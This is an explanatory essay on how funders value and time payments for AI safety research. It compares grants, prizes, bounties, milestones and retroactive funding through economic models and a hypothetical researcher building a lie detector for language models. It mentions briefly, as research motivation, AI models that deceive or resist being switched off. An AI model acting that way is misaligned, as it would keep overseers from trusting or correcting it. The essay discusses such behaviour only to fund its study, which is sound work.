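# Prizes and Grants for AI Safety Research: How to Value the Work and When to Pay

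## What grants and prizes buy, and why AI safety research is hard to price

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The companies that build the systems do part of this research themselves. Foundations, governments and private donors fund much of the rest, mostly through grants, paid before or during the work, and occasionally through prizes, paid for results. Hardly anyone sells safety results, so few people know what they are worth. Funders have to estimate their value without a market price and decide whether to pay before, during or after the research, when they have more evidence to judge.

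### What the research produces

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute. Some of this work produces mathematical results. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley studied a simple game between a person and a robot. They proved that a robot uncertain about what the person wants does at least as well by letting a rational person switch it off as by stopping them from doing so. Other projects produce methods, such as the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to break a large model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope each component will match a concept a person can name,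 so that an inspector could look for signs of deception inside the model.

Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, and it typically produces a test suite. METR, a nonprofit, has collected software tasks and timed skilled people on them. It uses these measurements to estimate the length of task that a new AI model completes half the time. Testing also yields negative results. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team cut back its work on the autoencoders. DeepMind has no one to charge for that finding, though it probably saved other groups months of effort.

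### Why a safety result usually earns its author nothing

Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. The inputs to safety research are private goods, because a dollar, a computer chip or a researcher's week can go to only one project. The knowledge it produces is mostly public. Once a proof or a negative result is in a preprint, every AI developer in the world can use it without paying.

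Suppose a monitoring method would cost $400,000 to develop and would spare each of ten AI companies $100,000 in expected losses from accidents. Together the companies would save $1 million, so the method is worth developing. But no single company will spend $400,000 to save $100,000, and each would rather the others paid (economists call this free-riding). The $1 million also leaves out the benefit to people outside the companies whom the accidents would have hurt, and they presumably have the most to gain.

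All of this applies to research outside AI too. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 why private firms underinvest in research. The paper adds that the shortfall is worse when an innovation has benefits that carry no price, such as a vaccine's protection of people who never took it. AI safety research is close to the extreme case because its main benefit is preventing a disaster.

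The value of safety research also depends on who adopts it. For some public goods a single success is enough, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) might be one. For others, the least careful participant sets the level of protection. Unsafe AI development in one country, for example, can endanger all the rest. A safety method can be both kinds of good. One team can discover it for everyone, but it offers little protection if the most reckless developer ignores it, and the discoverer can do almost nothing to prevent that.

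Some safety work does find buyers. Several funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by an online funding platform, now invest in for-profit companies as well as making grants, presumably because they expect some of those companies to find customers. Test suites can sell too. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the nonprofit Epoch AI. But FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, and Epoch AI still relies mainly on donations, according to its *Funders* page.

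Safety research that also makes AI more capable is an awkward case for charitable funders. Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work separates cleanly from capabilities, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They count reliability improvements and much technical alignment research as entangled with capabilities. For example, one of the 60 grants that UK AISI announced went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training procedure whose outcomes developers could predict and perhaps steer towards safer models. The same project will test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies have reasons to pay for that part even if they don't care about safety, so a donor's money adds less there. A donor who thinks that AI is already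 advancing too fast may count that part as a harm.

### One project under six forms of payment

Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for effort, from pull funding, which pays for results. Pull funding needs more exact wording. Clancy and colleagues observe that a funder can support "work to improve pandemic preparedness" in roughly those words, but a payment for success needs a specific criterion, such as a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus.

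Lena, an imaginary researcher, has just finished a doctorate and wants to build a lie detector for language models. The program would read a model's internal activity and flag answers that contradict what the model internally represents as true. She needs a year and $120,000 for salary and computing.

A grant is money that a funder pays before or during research, based on a proposal or a track record. Lena writes a proposal, and a foundation that likes it pays her $120,000 before she starts. If the detector fails, Lena keeps the money, and the foundation has bought an honest attempt and perhaps a useful negative result.

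The foundation could pay $60,000 at the start, $30,000 when she releases a collection of 1,000 verified lies by language models, and $30,000 when her detector catches more of them than the best existing technique does. The two later sums are milestone payments, parts of a grant that the funder releases only when the recipient meets a stated condition.

The funder of an inducement prize promises money in advance to whoever meets a stated goal or submits the best entry. For example, it might offer $500,000 to the first team whose detector catches 95% of the lies in a hidden set of models, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest answers. The funder doesn't need to have heard of Lena, and a team on another continent can win, which is much of the attraction. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, recommends prizes where the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to verify. But the entrants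 bear the risk. Lena must find the $120,000 herself, and if another team wins first, she has lost a year. She also has a reason to hide her partial findings, so rival teams will repeat each other's work.

A measurement fixed in advance determines who wins that prize, which makes it a scored contest. In a judged prize, a panel decides based on its opinion, as it would have to for most theoretical work. Scored contests invite the Goodhart effect, in which a measure tends to lose its meaning once people earn money by raising it. Lena might tune her detector to quirks of the hidden test and end up with something useless elsewhere. In judged prizes, Delaney expects entrants to work out what the judges like and write for that.

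A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each item of a stated kind, for example $2,000 for every new type of lie that a published detector misses. Lena could earn a few bounties quickly, but they would not cover the cost of building her own detector.

Suppose instead that nobody offers Lena anything and she builds the detector on her savings. Two years later, three companies are using it, and a committee gives her $50,000. This is a recognition prize, money for finished work that nobody had specifically promised to reward. It may encourage other people, but it didn't influence Lena's decision to start.

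The promise of retroactive funding is meant to reach Lena before that decision. The funder says it will pay for work after its value has become visible, and says so early enough for people to start work expecting the money. A fund might announce that each year it will reward the most valuable finished work on deception in AI. It names no target, so Lena has to guess what it will value and trust that it will still be solvent and willing to pay. In the meantime, she might raise cash by selling an investor an impact certificate, a tradable claim on whatever the fund later pays for her project.

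### Who was paying in 2026

Foundations supply most of the money that Manifund tracks. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Governments and AI companies also contribute. The British institute runs a pooled fund with Canadian and Australian partners, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have put money into it. Two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, have a joint programme for universities. Small donors can choose projects on Manifund's site or give to its regrantors, who are individuals chosen to make grants from a budget using their own judgement.

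### The valuation problem

Unlike buyers of most things, AI safety funders mostly can't see what others pay for what they're buying. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving largely funds, says in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that funders instead use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the outcomes of similar past grants. They do calculate some things, such as how many people will attend a conference, but attendance doesn't show how much the conference matters.

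In other fields, a funder can sometimes let customers decide what an innovation is worth. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, noted that prizes had typically gone to demonstration projects rather than to innovations usable at scale, and proposed tying the reward to a market test. Their example was a $1.5 billion commitment to subsidise purchases of a pneumococcal vaccine. A funder can't use a market test to value a theorem about off-switches, because nobody buys the theorem.

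A funder also cannot easily define success. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a policymaker can describe but for which they cannot say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. Success is easier to define in some parts of the field. Delaney thinks a funder could write a detailed technical specification for hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips, but is pessimistic about doing the same for alignment, and places AI control (restraining a model that may be misaligned) between the two.

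Funders therefore have to rely on judgement, which few people are in a position to exercise. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that a grantmaker has to assess the applicant's diagnosis of the field, the project, and the applicant's ability to carry it out, all together. Paying for finished work removes the need to assess ability, but somebody still has to understand the result. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that most of the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend on AI is held up because there are only a tiny number of advisers.

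A commenter who has served as a temporary evaluator for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted this. Evaluators there spend a month or two allocating millions of dollars using common sense. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the other fund should stop. Muehlhauser answered that some good organisations fall below Coefficient's bar for returns, and that his staff don't have time to get to others. The disagreement mostly depends on whether slow vetting picks better projects than quick vetting, and neither of them had evidence that it does.

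Even a perfect judge of today's research would find it hard to price, because much of its value depends on systems nobody has built yet. UK AISI warns that methods that work on current models may fail on later ones. Delaney similarly says that prizes for particular interpretability approaches could look irrelevant within a year, and cites the decline of sparse autoencoders.

The value may also be negative. According to Manifund, in 2026 the organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of outside groups to answer positive, negative or abstain on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. Opinions can also change after a grant is paid. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post called Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" with hindsight, though that is one person's view and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

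The missing comparison matters for successful projects too. A funder wants to know the counterfactual value of its money, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Lena would have built her detector anyway, a $50,000 prize for it bought very little, however good the detector is. Delaney concedes that a prize can go to work it did not cause.

### The timing problem

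Lena's rent is due in the first month, before a prize would pay out. Clancy and colleagues explain that when a scheme pays on delivery, researchers must finance themselves until then, usually at a higher cost of capital than a government faces, and that the burden grows with the wait. Researchers who stay in may try harder because more depends on success, but those without savings drop out, and one of them may have had the best idea. Delaney adds that researchers may be too cautious to risk a year's work on a prize even when the risk would be worthwhile for society.

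Slow grants do similar damage. 80,000 Hours quotes Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, on two researchers who left a major AI company to found an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the organisation probably wouldn't exist if the grant decision had been slower. This is a funder's account of its own grant, but it is plausible.

Evidence of a result's value can take years to appear. Ten years after the off-switch proof, it is still hard to say how much the theorem will help with the advanced systems that motivated it. A funder who waits learns more, and Delaney gives two other reasons to wait: the money may more than double if investment returns are very high, and future AI systems might help to judge the entries. A commenter on Delaney's essay replied that investment returns justify waiting only if the funder expects better returns than the researcher does.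 If everyone can double their money in a year, £1 million today is worth as much to a researcher as £2 million next year. Lena, who has no capital and needs money to live on, would probably value the early money even more.

Waiting is also riskier in AI safety than in most sciences. A vaccine that arrives five years late still saves lives from then on, but a method for keeping an AI system under control may be worth very little if it arrives after the system has caused the harm. Blomquist and colleagues expect that adding safety measures after deployment will be far harder than building them in beforehand.

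## Economic theory: setting a price for research of unknown value

Economists first approached this problem by comparing patents with the alternatives. A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed number of years, so customers rather than officials decide how large the reward is. John Stuart Mill preferred patents to government rewards because a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion" (quoted in Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001, *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*). Safety funders mostly can't copy this arrangement, but economists' models show how much a funder has to know for each alternative to work.

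### What the funder has to know

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts in a formal model. Contracts, like grants, are a form of push funding. The result depends on who knows the value of a solution, the cost of an attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

A sponsor who uses contracts decides how many teams will work on the problem, and needs all three numbers to decide well. A sponsor who offers a prize sets only the sum. Researchers then use their own knowledge of costs and chances to decide whether to enter, but the sponsor still has to know roughly what a solution is worth. Under a patent system the sponsor needs none of these numbers, because inventions that customers value more earn more. But patent holders charge monopoly prices, which keep out some people who would have paid more than the cost of production. Wright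 found that rewards work better than patents if the government's information is good enough, according to Shavell and van Ypersele's summary of the result. In his model, none of the three reaches the ideal outcome, according to *Prizes vs Patents*, an online summary of this literature.

Shavell and van Ypersele studied the simpler case of one inventor, who knows the demand for a product before investing in it, and a government that knows only the odds. Suppose the product will be worth either $4 million or $16 million to its users, with equal probability, and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A patent holder who charges the monopoly price keeps half of that value, customers get a quarter, and the last quarter is lost because some people don't buy at that price. The inventor therefore expects to earn $2 million or $8 million. Both sums are too low, since they are only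 half the product's value, but the inventor earns four times as much from the more valuable product.

The government could instead pay a reward and let everyone make the product. In Shavell and van Ypersele's model, the best fixed reward equals the average value, here $10 million. No value is lost to monopoly pricing, but the inventor has the same incentive to work on either product, and so puts too much effort into the less valuable one and too little into the more valuable one. They concluded that patents have no general advantage over rewards, and showed that letting inventors choose between a patent and a reward is better than offering patents alone. If an inventor chooses a moderate reward, the public avoids the monopoly price, and otherwise the outcome is the same as under patents alone. Rewards work better if the government can adjust them to later sales.

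The right to choose also protects inventors, who can turn down a low offer and keep the patent. A researcher who proves a safety theorem has no patent to keep, so they must accept whatever the committee thinks is fair.

### Kremer's auction, and why it needs a buyer

In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) proposed a way to learn an invention's value from companies that know the industry. The example below uses hypothetical bids.

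1. An inventor asks the government for an auction, and companies submit sealed bids for the patent. The top three bids are $10 million, $9 million and $8 million.
2. The government estimates what the patent is worth to a private owner. Kremer suggested starting from the third-highest bid, so that an inventor who wanted to inflate the price would have to bribe three companies. If the highest bid is usually 1.25 times the third, the estimate is $10 million.
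3. The government multiplies the estimate by a fixed markup, to allow for benefits that an owner can't collect. With a markup of two it offers $20 million. The inventor may refuse and keep the patent.
4. If the inventor accepts, the government draws lots. Nine times in ten, say, it puts the invention in the public domain. Otherwise it sells the patent to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid, $9 million.

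The lottery gives companies a reason to bid honestly, since any of them might have to buy. Kremer based the markup on studies suggesting that society's return on research is at least twice the private return. He estimated that the ratio would be 2.5 if monopoly pricing stopped wasting part of the benefit. If a quarter of research spending goes on copying existing products, as he guessed, the ratio for original work is about 3.3. To be cautious, he used a markup of two in most of his analysis.

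The markup also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. Suppose the bidders know only that a patent is worth between $10 million and $30 million, with every value equally likely. Without a markup, the inventor would sell only when the bid exceeded the true value, so sensible bidders would offer no more than $10 million and the inventor would keep the patent. With a markup of two, bidders can safely bid $20 million, because the government then offers $40 million and the inventor always sells.

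The auction depends on bidders who would profit from owning the result. A company that owned the off-switch theorem could not charge anyone for believing it, so the bids would be zero, and so would a price set at twice the bids. Kremer accepted that auctions don't suit industries with very few bidders or inventions that patents protect badly. For those he suggested multiplying later sales by an official estimate of the benefit per unit. A free safety method has no sales. A funder could count its users instead, but someone would still have to estimate the benefit to each user and to everyone else, which is the kind of judgement the auction was supposed to make unnecessary.

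An auction could misprice safety results even when companies do bid on them. The fixed markup works only if social value is roughly the same multiple of private value for every invention. If companies bid $5 million for a tool that makes chatbots more reliable and $100,000 for a containment method that matters only in a rare disaster, the government would pay fifty times as much for the first, although the second may well be worth more to the public. The lottery also has a drawback, because one time in ten a single company would own a safety method that all its rivals ought to be using.

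Later economists have looked for other market evidence. Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010), in *Prizes and Patents*, studied rewards that use what people other than the inventor learn about an innovation's quality. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* develops a model in which sales guide the payment, even though the inventor may manipulate them. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, objected to the whole programme, arguing that government prizes should not replace market prices because market prices guide inventors as circumstances change. This objection is reasonable for drugs or refrigerators but hardly applies to safety research.

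### How many teams a prize attracts

A safety funder who offers a prize therefore has to choose the sum without help from a market, and the sum determines how many teams take part. Suppose a foundation offers $1 million for a lie detector that passes a stated test, and will split the money equally among all the teams that pass. Each attempt costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. Anyone may enter, which economists call free entry. With *n* teams at work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so each team can expect to win

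$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / *n*.

With sixteen teams this comes to $50,919, slightly more than an attempt costs. A seventeenth team would bring it down to $49,013, so sixteen enter. Together they spend $800,000 and give the foundation about an 81% chance of a solution.

If a solution is worth exactly $1 million, sixteen teams are far too many. Each team considers its average winnings, but the public benefits only from how much an extra team raises the chance of a solution. The sixteenth team raises it by about two percentage points, which is worth roughly $20,600 but takes $50,000 of work. Seven teams would be best, spending $350,000 for a 52% chance of a solution. The net gain would be about $172,000, compared with less than $15,000 with sixteen teams.

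Free entry can also attract too few teams, as Maurer and Scotchmer's *Procuring Knowledge* (2003) showed by adapting Wright's model. This happens when a solution is worth much more than the reward, which is presumably common in safety. If the detector is worth $10 million, 29 teams would be best. Sixteen would be best only if it is worth between $2.4 million and $2.7 million.

Even so, the foundation should not offer the full $10 million. About 200 teams would enter and together spend nearly all of it. A prize of $1.53 million would attract 29 teams, the ideal number. Maurer and Scotchmer likewise concluded that a sponsor who expects research to cost far less than it is worth should set the prize far below its value.

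The example also assumes that the teams try different approaches. If they all pursued the same idea, and so succeeded or failed together, at most two would enter, and the second would add nothing.

### Grants to the same teams, or to fewer

The foundation could instead give each of the sixteen teams a $50,000 grant. It would get the same research and the same 81% chance of success, and would pay $800,000 whether or not any team succeeded. The prize costs $1 million if a team succeeds and nothing otherwise, or about $815,000 on average. The main difference is that the prize moves the risk of failure onto the teams.

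Grants do let the foundation choose the number of teams. Five grants cost $250,000. Suppose five of the sixteen teams each have a 25% chance of finding a solution and the other eleven each have 3%, so the average is about 10%. A foundation that picks five teams at random has a 41% chance of getting a solution, while one that can recognise the five strong teams has a 76% chance. Funding all sixteen teams would raise this only to 83%, at more than three times the cost.

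That foundation has a good reason to prefer a prize. A weak team can expect to win at most $30,000, so it stays out if it knows it is weak. The five strong teams enter, and the chance of a solution is again 76%. But the foundation now pays $763,000 on average for research that cost $250,000.

| Arrangement | Teams at work | Cost of the research | Funder pays on average | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
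| $1 million prize, identical teams | 16 | $800,000 | $815,000 | 81% |
| Grants to all, identical teams | 16 | $800,000 | $800,000 | 81% |
| Grants to five, picked at random | 5 | $250,000 | $250,000 | 41% |
| Grants to the five strong teams | 5 | $250,000 | $250,000 | 76% |
| $1 million prize, teams know their strength | 5 | $250,000 | $763,000 | 76% |

A smaller prize would save most of the difference. A prize of $330,000 is just enough to keep all five strong teams in, and it costs about $252,000 on average. To set it, the foundation needs to know how likely a strong team is to succeed, but not which teams are strong. If each strong team's chance is really 20%, only three will enter and the chance of a solution falls to 49%. The prize also won't keep weak teams out if they think they are strong, which seems plausible among people who choose research careers.

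A prize also protects the foundation in a similar way if it underestimates how hard the problem is. Suppose each team's chance of success is only 2%, and the teams know this but the foundation doesn't. Nobody enters the $1 million contest, and the foundation keeps its money. With sixteen grants, it would have spent $800,000 for a 28% chance that at least one team succeeded.

Grantmakers have a slower way to sort researchers. Maurer and Scotchmer asked why anyone does the work after receiving money the funder can't take back. They answered that researchers who deliver nothing get no more grants. Suppose an honest attempt costs a researcher $100,000, each grant pays $120,000, and she discounts future income at 5% a year. If she keeps the grant without doing the work, she saves $100,000 but gives up a $20,000 surplus on every later project. She gains from doing the work only if she expects at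 least one fundable idea every four years. Less inventive people take the money once and then can't get more, so over time the grants go to researchers with plenty of ideas. Rietzke (2015) also found that grants can separate good researchers from weak ones when the funder can't observe the difference.

This threat works only if the researcher gives enough weight to the future. A researcher who discounts at 25% a year, perhaps because she expects AI systems to take over her work, needs five times as many ideas before honesty is in her interest. The basic model also assumes that honest work always succeeds. Safety research often fails even when the work is honest, so a grantmaker has to judge whether a failed project was a fair attempt.

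### Results that only experts can check

The lie-detector contest had a test clear enough for a court to enforce. Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish between value that other people can observe and value that a court can verify. Specialists might agree that Lena's paper was the best of the year on deception, but no contract could set a payment based on their agreement. A funder could then deny that the paper deserved anything, and researchers who foresee this won't start the work.

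A simple remedy is for the funder to promise that somebody will receive the prize. The funder then cannot save money by understating the entries' quality and has no reason to pass over the best one. This works without a court, but the funder must be able to recognise the best entry and must pay even when every entry is poor.

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a tournament of this kind. Each team pays for a series of attempts and keeps its best result, and at the deadline the sponsor gives a fixed prize to the best result overall. Taylor found that the sponsor does better to limit the number of teams and charge them an entry fee. When a team faces more rivals, it is less likely to win, so it stops searching sooner.

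In a textbook contest where a team's chance of winning $1 million equals its share of what all the teams spend, each team spends less as more teams enter. With two teams, each does best to spend $250,000. With ten, each spends only $90,000, although the total rises from $500,000 to $900,000. In the sixteen-team example, every attempt cost the same, so extra teams could only improve the odds. Where the quality of an attempt depends on how much a team puts into it, two substantial projects may beat ten small ones. Having many teams is still better for a problem that needs one lucky idea.

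Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, studied a buyer who can't verify quality and inventors who can't sell their results elsewhere, which is close to the situation in AI safety. They found that, in a large class of contests, the buyer does best to invite just two suppliers and let each name the prize it wants if its result is picked. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap that supplier so that the other keeps trying.

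This kind of rivalry wastes some work. Maurer and Scotchmer give a simplified version in which two equally able teams commit to prices before they begin. For example, suppose either team could produce a result worth $1 million for $250,000. Each team chooses its price at random, because its rival could undercut a predictable price, and stays out altogether a quarter of the time. Both teams do the work 56% of the time, and neither does 6% of the time. The average net gain is $562,500, compared with $750,000 if one team did the job alone. The buyer tolerates the duplication because a lone supplier could demand nearly the whole value.

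Someone still has to choose the two. Open entry may let in the wrong firm. In another of Maurer and Scotchmer's examples, a $100 prize can support only one of two firms, and the firm with costs of $70 may enter before the firm with costs of $60. They describe an auction that gives each firm a reason to state truthfully how much net value it would produce, but the sponsor must be able to verify the value afterwards. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) proposed auctioning the places in a contest, so that confident teams would bid the most, but young researchers with no savings would lose such an auction however good they were.

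Entrants must also trust the judges. A quick 2022 study by Rethink Priorities, which took a self-described junior generalist about 16 hours, considered a very large alignment prize. It credits alignment researcher Mark Xu with the point that entrants need a clearer target than the approval of five alignment researchers. Without one, outsiders may never enter, or may reject the verdict. The study recommends questions closer to engineering, where everyone can see whether a solution works. Such questions make the prize easier to trust, but they also reward the parts of safety that are easiest to test.

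### What a measured reward leaves out

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can be worse than no reward. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes time spent on it more profitable, so the worker shifts time to it from other tasks.

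Suppose Lena works 40 hours a week on her detector. She spends 20 hours raising its score on a benchmark and 20 checking whether it works on models unlike those in the benchmark. Neither activity is worth much without the other, so we can model the value of her week as the product of the two, 20 × 20 = 400. On a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she splits her time, so she does as her funder asks. If the funder then adds a bonus for the benchmark score, she spends all 40 hours on raising it, and the value of her week falls to zero. Even a one-dollar bonus would have this effect, because she has no other reason to prefer one split over another.

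Holmström and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for an extreme case, in which fixed pay is best even though the employer measures one task perfectly and the worker doesn't mind risk. In less extreme cases some bonus is worthwhile, but it should be smaller the more easily workers can shift effort away from the unmeasured task. They also recommended putting measurable and unmeasurable work into separate jobs. A safety funder could do this by offering outsiders a bounty for higher scores and paying salaried researchers to check whether the improvements are real.

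Many researchers would no doubt keep checking their work even if it lost them the bonus, but a contest will still tend to pay those who check least. Lena chose the field because she worries about deceptive AI, so she would probably keep checking her detector. But she competes with teams that put every hour into the score, and they will tend to win.

The model offers a theoretical explanation of the Goodhart effect. While Lena was on a salary, her benchmark score was decent evidence of how good the detector was, because she was also checking it. The bonus led her to stop checking, so the same score is now much weaker evidence. Kremer's example involves fraud rather than neglect. If the government paid a reward for each product sold containing an invention, General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claim the money. A safety fund that paid by the number of AI systems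 using a method would create the same temptation, since a developer could add a trivial filter to a popular chatbot.

A fixed measure can also exclude good work. Kremer describes a $1 million Rockefeller Foundation prize for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99% accurate, take less than twenty minutes and cost less than 25 cents to make, among other conditions. He points out that a slightly less accurate test might be much cheaper and simpler to use but would win nothing. The foundation could have let a panel weigh accuracy against cost, but entrants would then have had to trust the panel.

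The same diversion can affect a whole field. Delaney warns that a large prize may draw people to its topic from more important work. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, safety researchers as a group are the worker, and the topics without prizes are the unmeasured tasks. The harm depends on where the entrants come from. A prize takes work away from other safety topics if an interpretability team drops its own project to compete for it, but not if the entrants are outsiders who would otherwise have done no safety research.

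### Secrecy between rivals

A contest can also stop teams from learning from each other. In the sixteen-team example, a team that finds a dead end gains nothing by announcing it, so others may spend $50,000 on the same dead end. Maurer and Scotchmer add that rivals can't trust each other's announcements, because a team that claims early progress may only want the others to give up. Academics also gain recognition by publishing, but a large prize gives them a reason to hold back.

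A grantmaker who sees all the teams' results can move money to the approach that is doing best. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of nuclear fusion, which has at least twenty approaches. When a Soviet reactor design called the tokamak did well in trials in the 1960s, public funders around the world shifted money towards it. The tokamak still hasn't led to a working power station, but Maurer and Scotchmer thought it mattered that researchers could respond to evidence that private competitors might have suppressed.

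Delaney replies that a funder can pay for openness by offering smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. Such a prize has to be large enough to compensate a team for giving up its lead. Suppose one of the sixteen teams finds a trick that raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. If it keeps the trick secret, it can expect to win about $153,000 of the $1 million. If it publishes and all sixteen teams use the trick, its expected winnings drop to about $62,000, so it will want more than $90,000 to publish. That could be worth paying, because sharing raises the chance of a solution from 86% to over 99%, provided the sixteen approaches stay independent once every team uses the same trick.

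The price is lower for a failure, because a team that has hit a dead end has no lead to protect. But somebody has to decide whether a partial result is a real advance and whether the team has disclosed all of it, including the details that make it work. For much of alignment research, only other alignment researchers could judge either question, and the best qualified may be competing for the same prize.

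## Economic theory: paying before, during or after the work

A funder that can't judge a proposal may still be able to judge the finished paper, so it may need less expertise if it pays after the work is done. When a project fails, the funder loses money if it paid at the start, while the researcher or her backers lose money if payment was due at the end.

Foundations can usually bear losses more easily than researchers can. A foundation that backs 100 independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, can expect about 20 successes and will seldom see fewer than 12. A researcher with a single project has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing, so she will want a good deal of extra money to take that risk.

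In return, late payment gives Lena a reason to finish. With a grant, she could lose interest in her lie detector halfway through and face no consequences until she applied for more money. She might also continue with a failing approach because her proposal promised it. If she expects to be paid for results, she has no financial reason to do either.

### The price of a three-year wait

Suppose a project costs $100,000 at the start and has a 20% chance of success. A foundation will pay for a success after three years, and investors who put up the money want a return of 15% a year. Over three years their $100,000 has to grow to about $152,000. Only one project in five pays anything, so a successful one has to bring in five times as much:

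$100,000 × 1.15³ / 0.2 ≈ $760,000.

A grant buys the same chance of success for $100,000, or $500,000 per success. If the foundation's savings earn 5% a year, it must set aside $657,000 today for each prize it will pay. The extra $157,000 is the cost of using the investors' capital instead of its own. That cost would disappear if the foundation also earned 15%. In return, the foundation gets the judgement of investors, who have a reason to choose carefully because they lose money on weak projects. The prize is cheaper per success only if the foundation's own grantmakers would pick projects that succeed less than about 15% of the time.

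Doubts about whether the funder will pay raise the required prize further. If investors think the foundation has only a 50% chance of paying, they need a prize of $1.52 million. An honest foundation pays that premium too, because investors can't tell that it is honest.

The result may also come too late. Suppose the foundation pays only for usable results, and there is a 25% chance that AI systems change so much before the payment date that nobody can use the result.

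| What investors expect | Chance that a project pays | Prize they need |
|---|---|---|
| Certain payment for any success | 20% | $760,000 |
| Payment only half likely | 10% | $1.52 million |
| One success in four too late to use | 15% | $1.01 million |
| Both problems | 7.5% | $2.03 million |

Grant-funded work can also arrive too late to be useful. With the same 25% chance of lateness, a foundation that makes grants pays $667,000 per usable result instead of $500,000. A prize makes lateness more likely only if researchers lose months looking for investors before they can start. But if a detector protects AI systems for two years and then becomes obsolete, a prize committee judging it in the third year may overlook the value it had. The foundation would have to promise to count past use.

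The funder also has to choose how long to wait. A prize paid after one year would have to be $575,000, and one paid after ten years about $2.02 million. Each extra year adds 15%, so waiting makes sense only while the evidence is still improving quickly. A benchmark score is available at once, and it may be clear after a year or two whether developers have adopted a method. Even ten years may be too short to judge the value of a theorem about off-switches.

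### Milestones as options to stop

Milestone payments let a funder get some evidence of whether a project will succeed before spending most of the money. Suppose the $100,000 project has a first stage that costs $30,000 and a second that costs $70,000, with a test in between. Every project that would succeed passes the test, and so does a quarter of the others. The foundation therefore funds the second stage for 40% of projects, spending $58,000 per project on average, and keeps its 20% chance of success. It pays an average of $290,000 per success, compared with $500,000 for an ordinary grant.

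A bad test can wipe out the saving. If half of the projects that would have succeeded fail the test, perhaps because good ideas often look poor at first, the foundation spends $51,000 on average for a 10% chance of success. That is $510,000 per success, slightly more than if it paid everything at the start.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes milestones for very large grants. A team would receive about $5 million for a year to show that it can turn spending on AI labour into safety results. If it succeeds, it would get $14 million, and later $108 million. The funder and the team would agree beforehand on the evidence needed to release the next grant. The post gives the example of a graph showing that a proxy for safety keeps rising as the team spends more. The proxy could be the number of distinct,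 badly misaligned "features" that interpretability tools find inside models and human experts confirm.

If eight teams start, two reach the second grant and one reaches the third, the funder spends $176 million. Promising the full $127 million to all eight would cost more than $1 billion. The option to stop is therefore very valuable, provided the graph reflects real progress. The post accepts that the proxies may stop tracking progress once teams aim for them (the Goodhart effect), and treats this as useful evidence for ending a programme. That is reasonable if someone notices the problem before the funder pays the $108 million.

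### Why anyone would believe the promise

A funder who breaks a promise to pay for finished safety research loses very little at first, because the paper is already public.

The main protection against a funder refusing to pay is its need to buy more research. If a fund refuses to pay $760,000 it owes, and investors then think it only 50% likely to keep its next promise, it has to offer $1.52 million for another result of the same kind. The extra $760,000 cancels out what it saved. A fund therefore has good reason to pay if it expects to operate for years, but not if it is about to close.

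Honest funders can also run out of money, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on a forum for charitable donors, quotes a warning that much expected future funding "depends on the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", which the post takes to mean wealth from AI companies. A researcher who works for three years on the promise of such money may go unpaid if those valuations fall, even if her research succeeds.

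The funder could put the prize money in a trust today. This resolves the doubt about solvency, but if the trust holds safe assets, the funder gives up the high investment returns that were one reason to pay late. The trustees still need to decide which work deserves the money. If the funder promises only that they will reward "valuable research", researchers may worry that the trustees' tastes will change, or that new trustees will have different ones.

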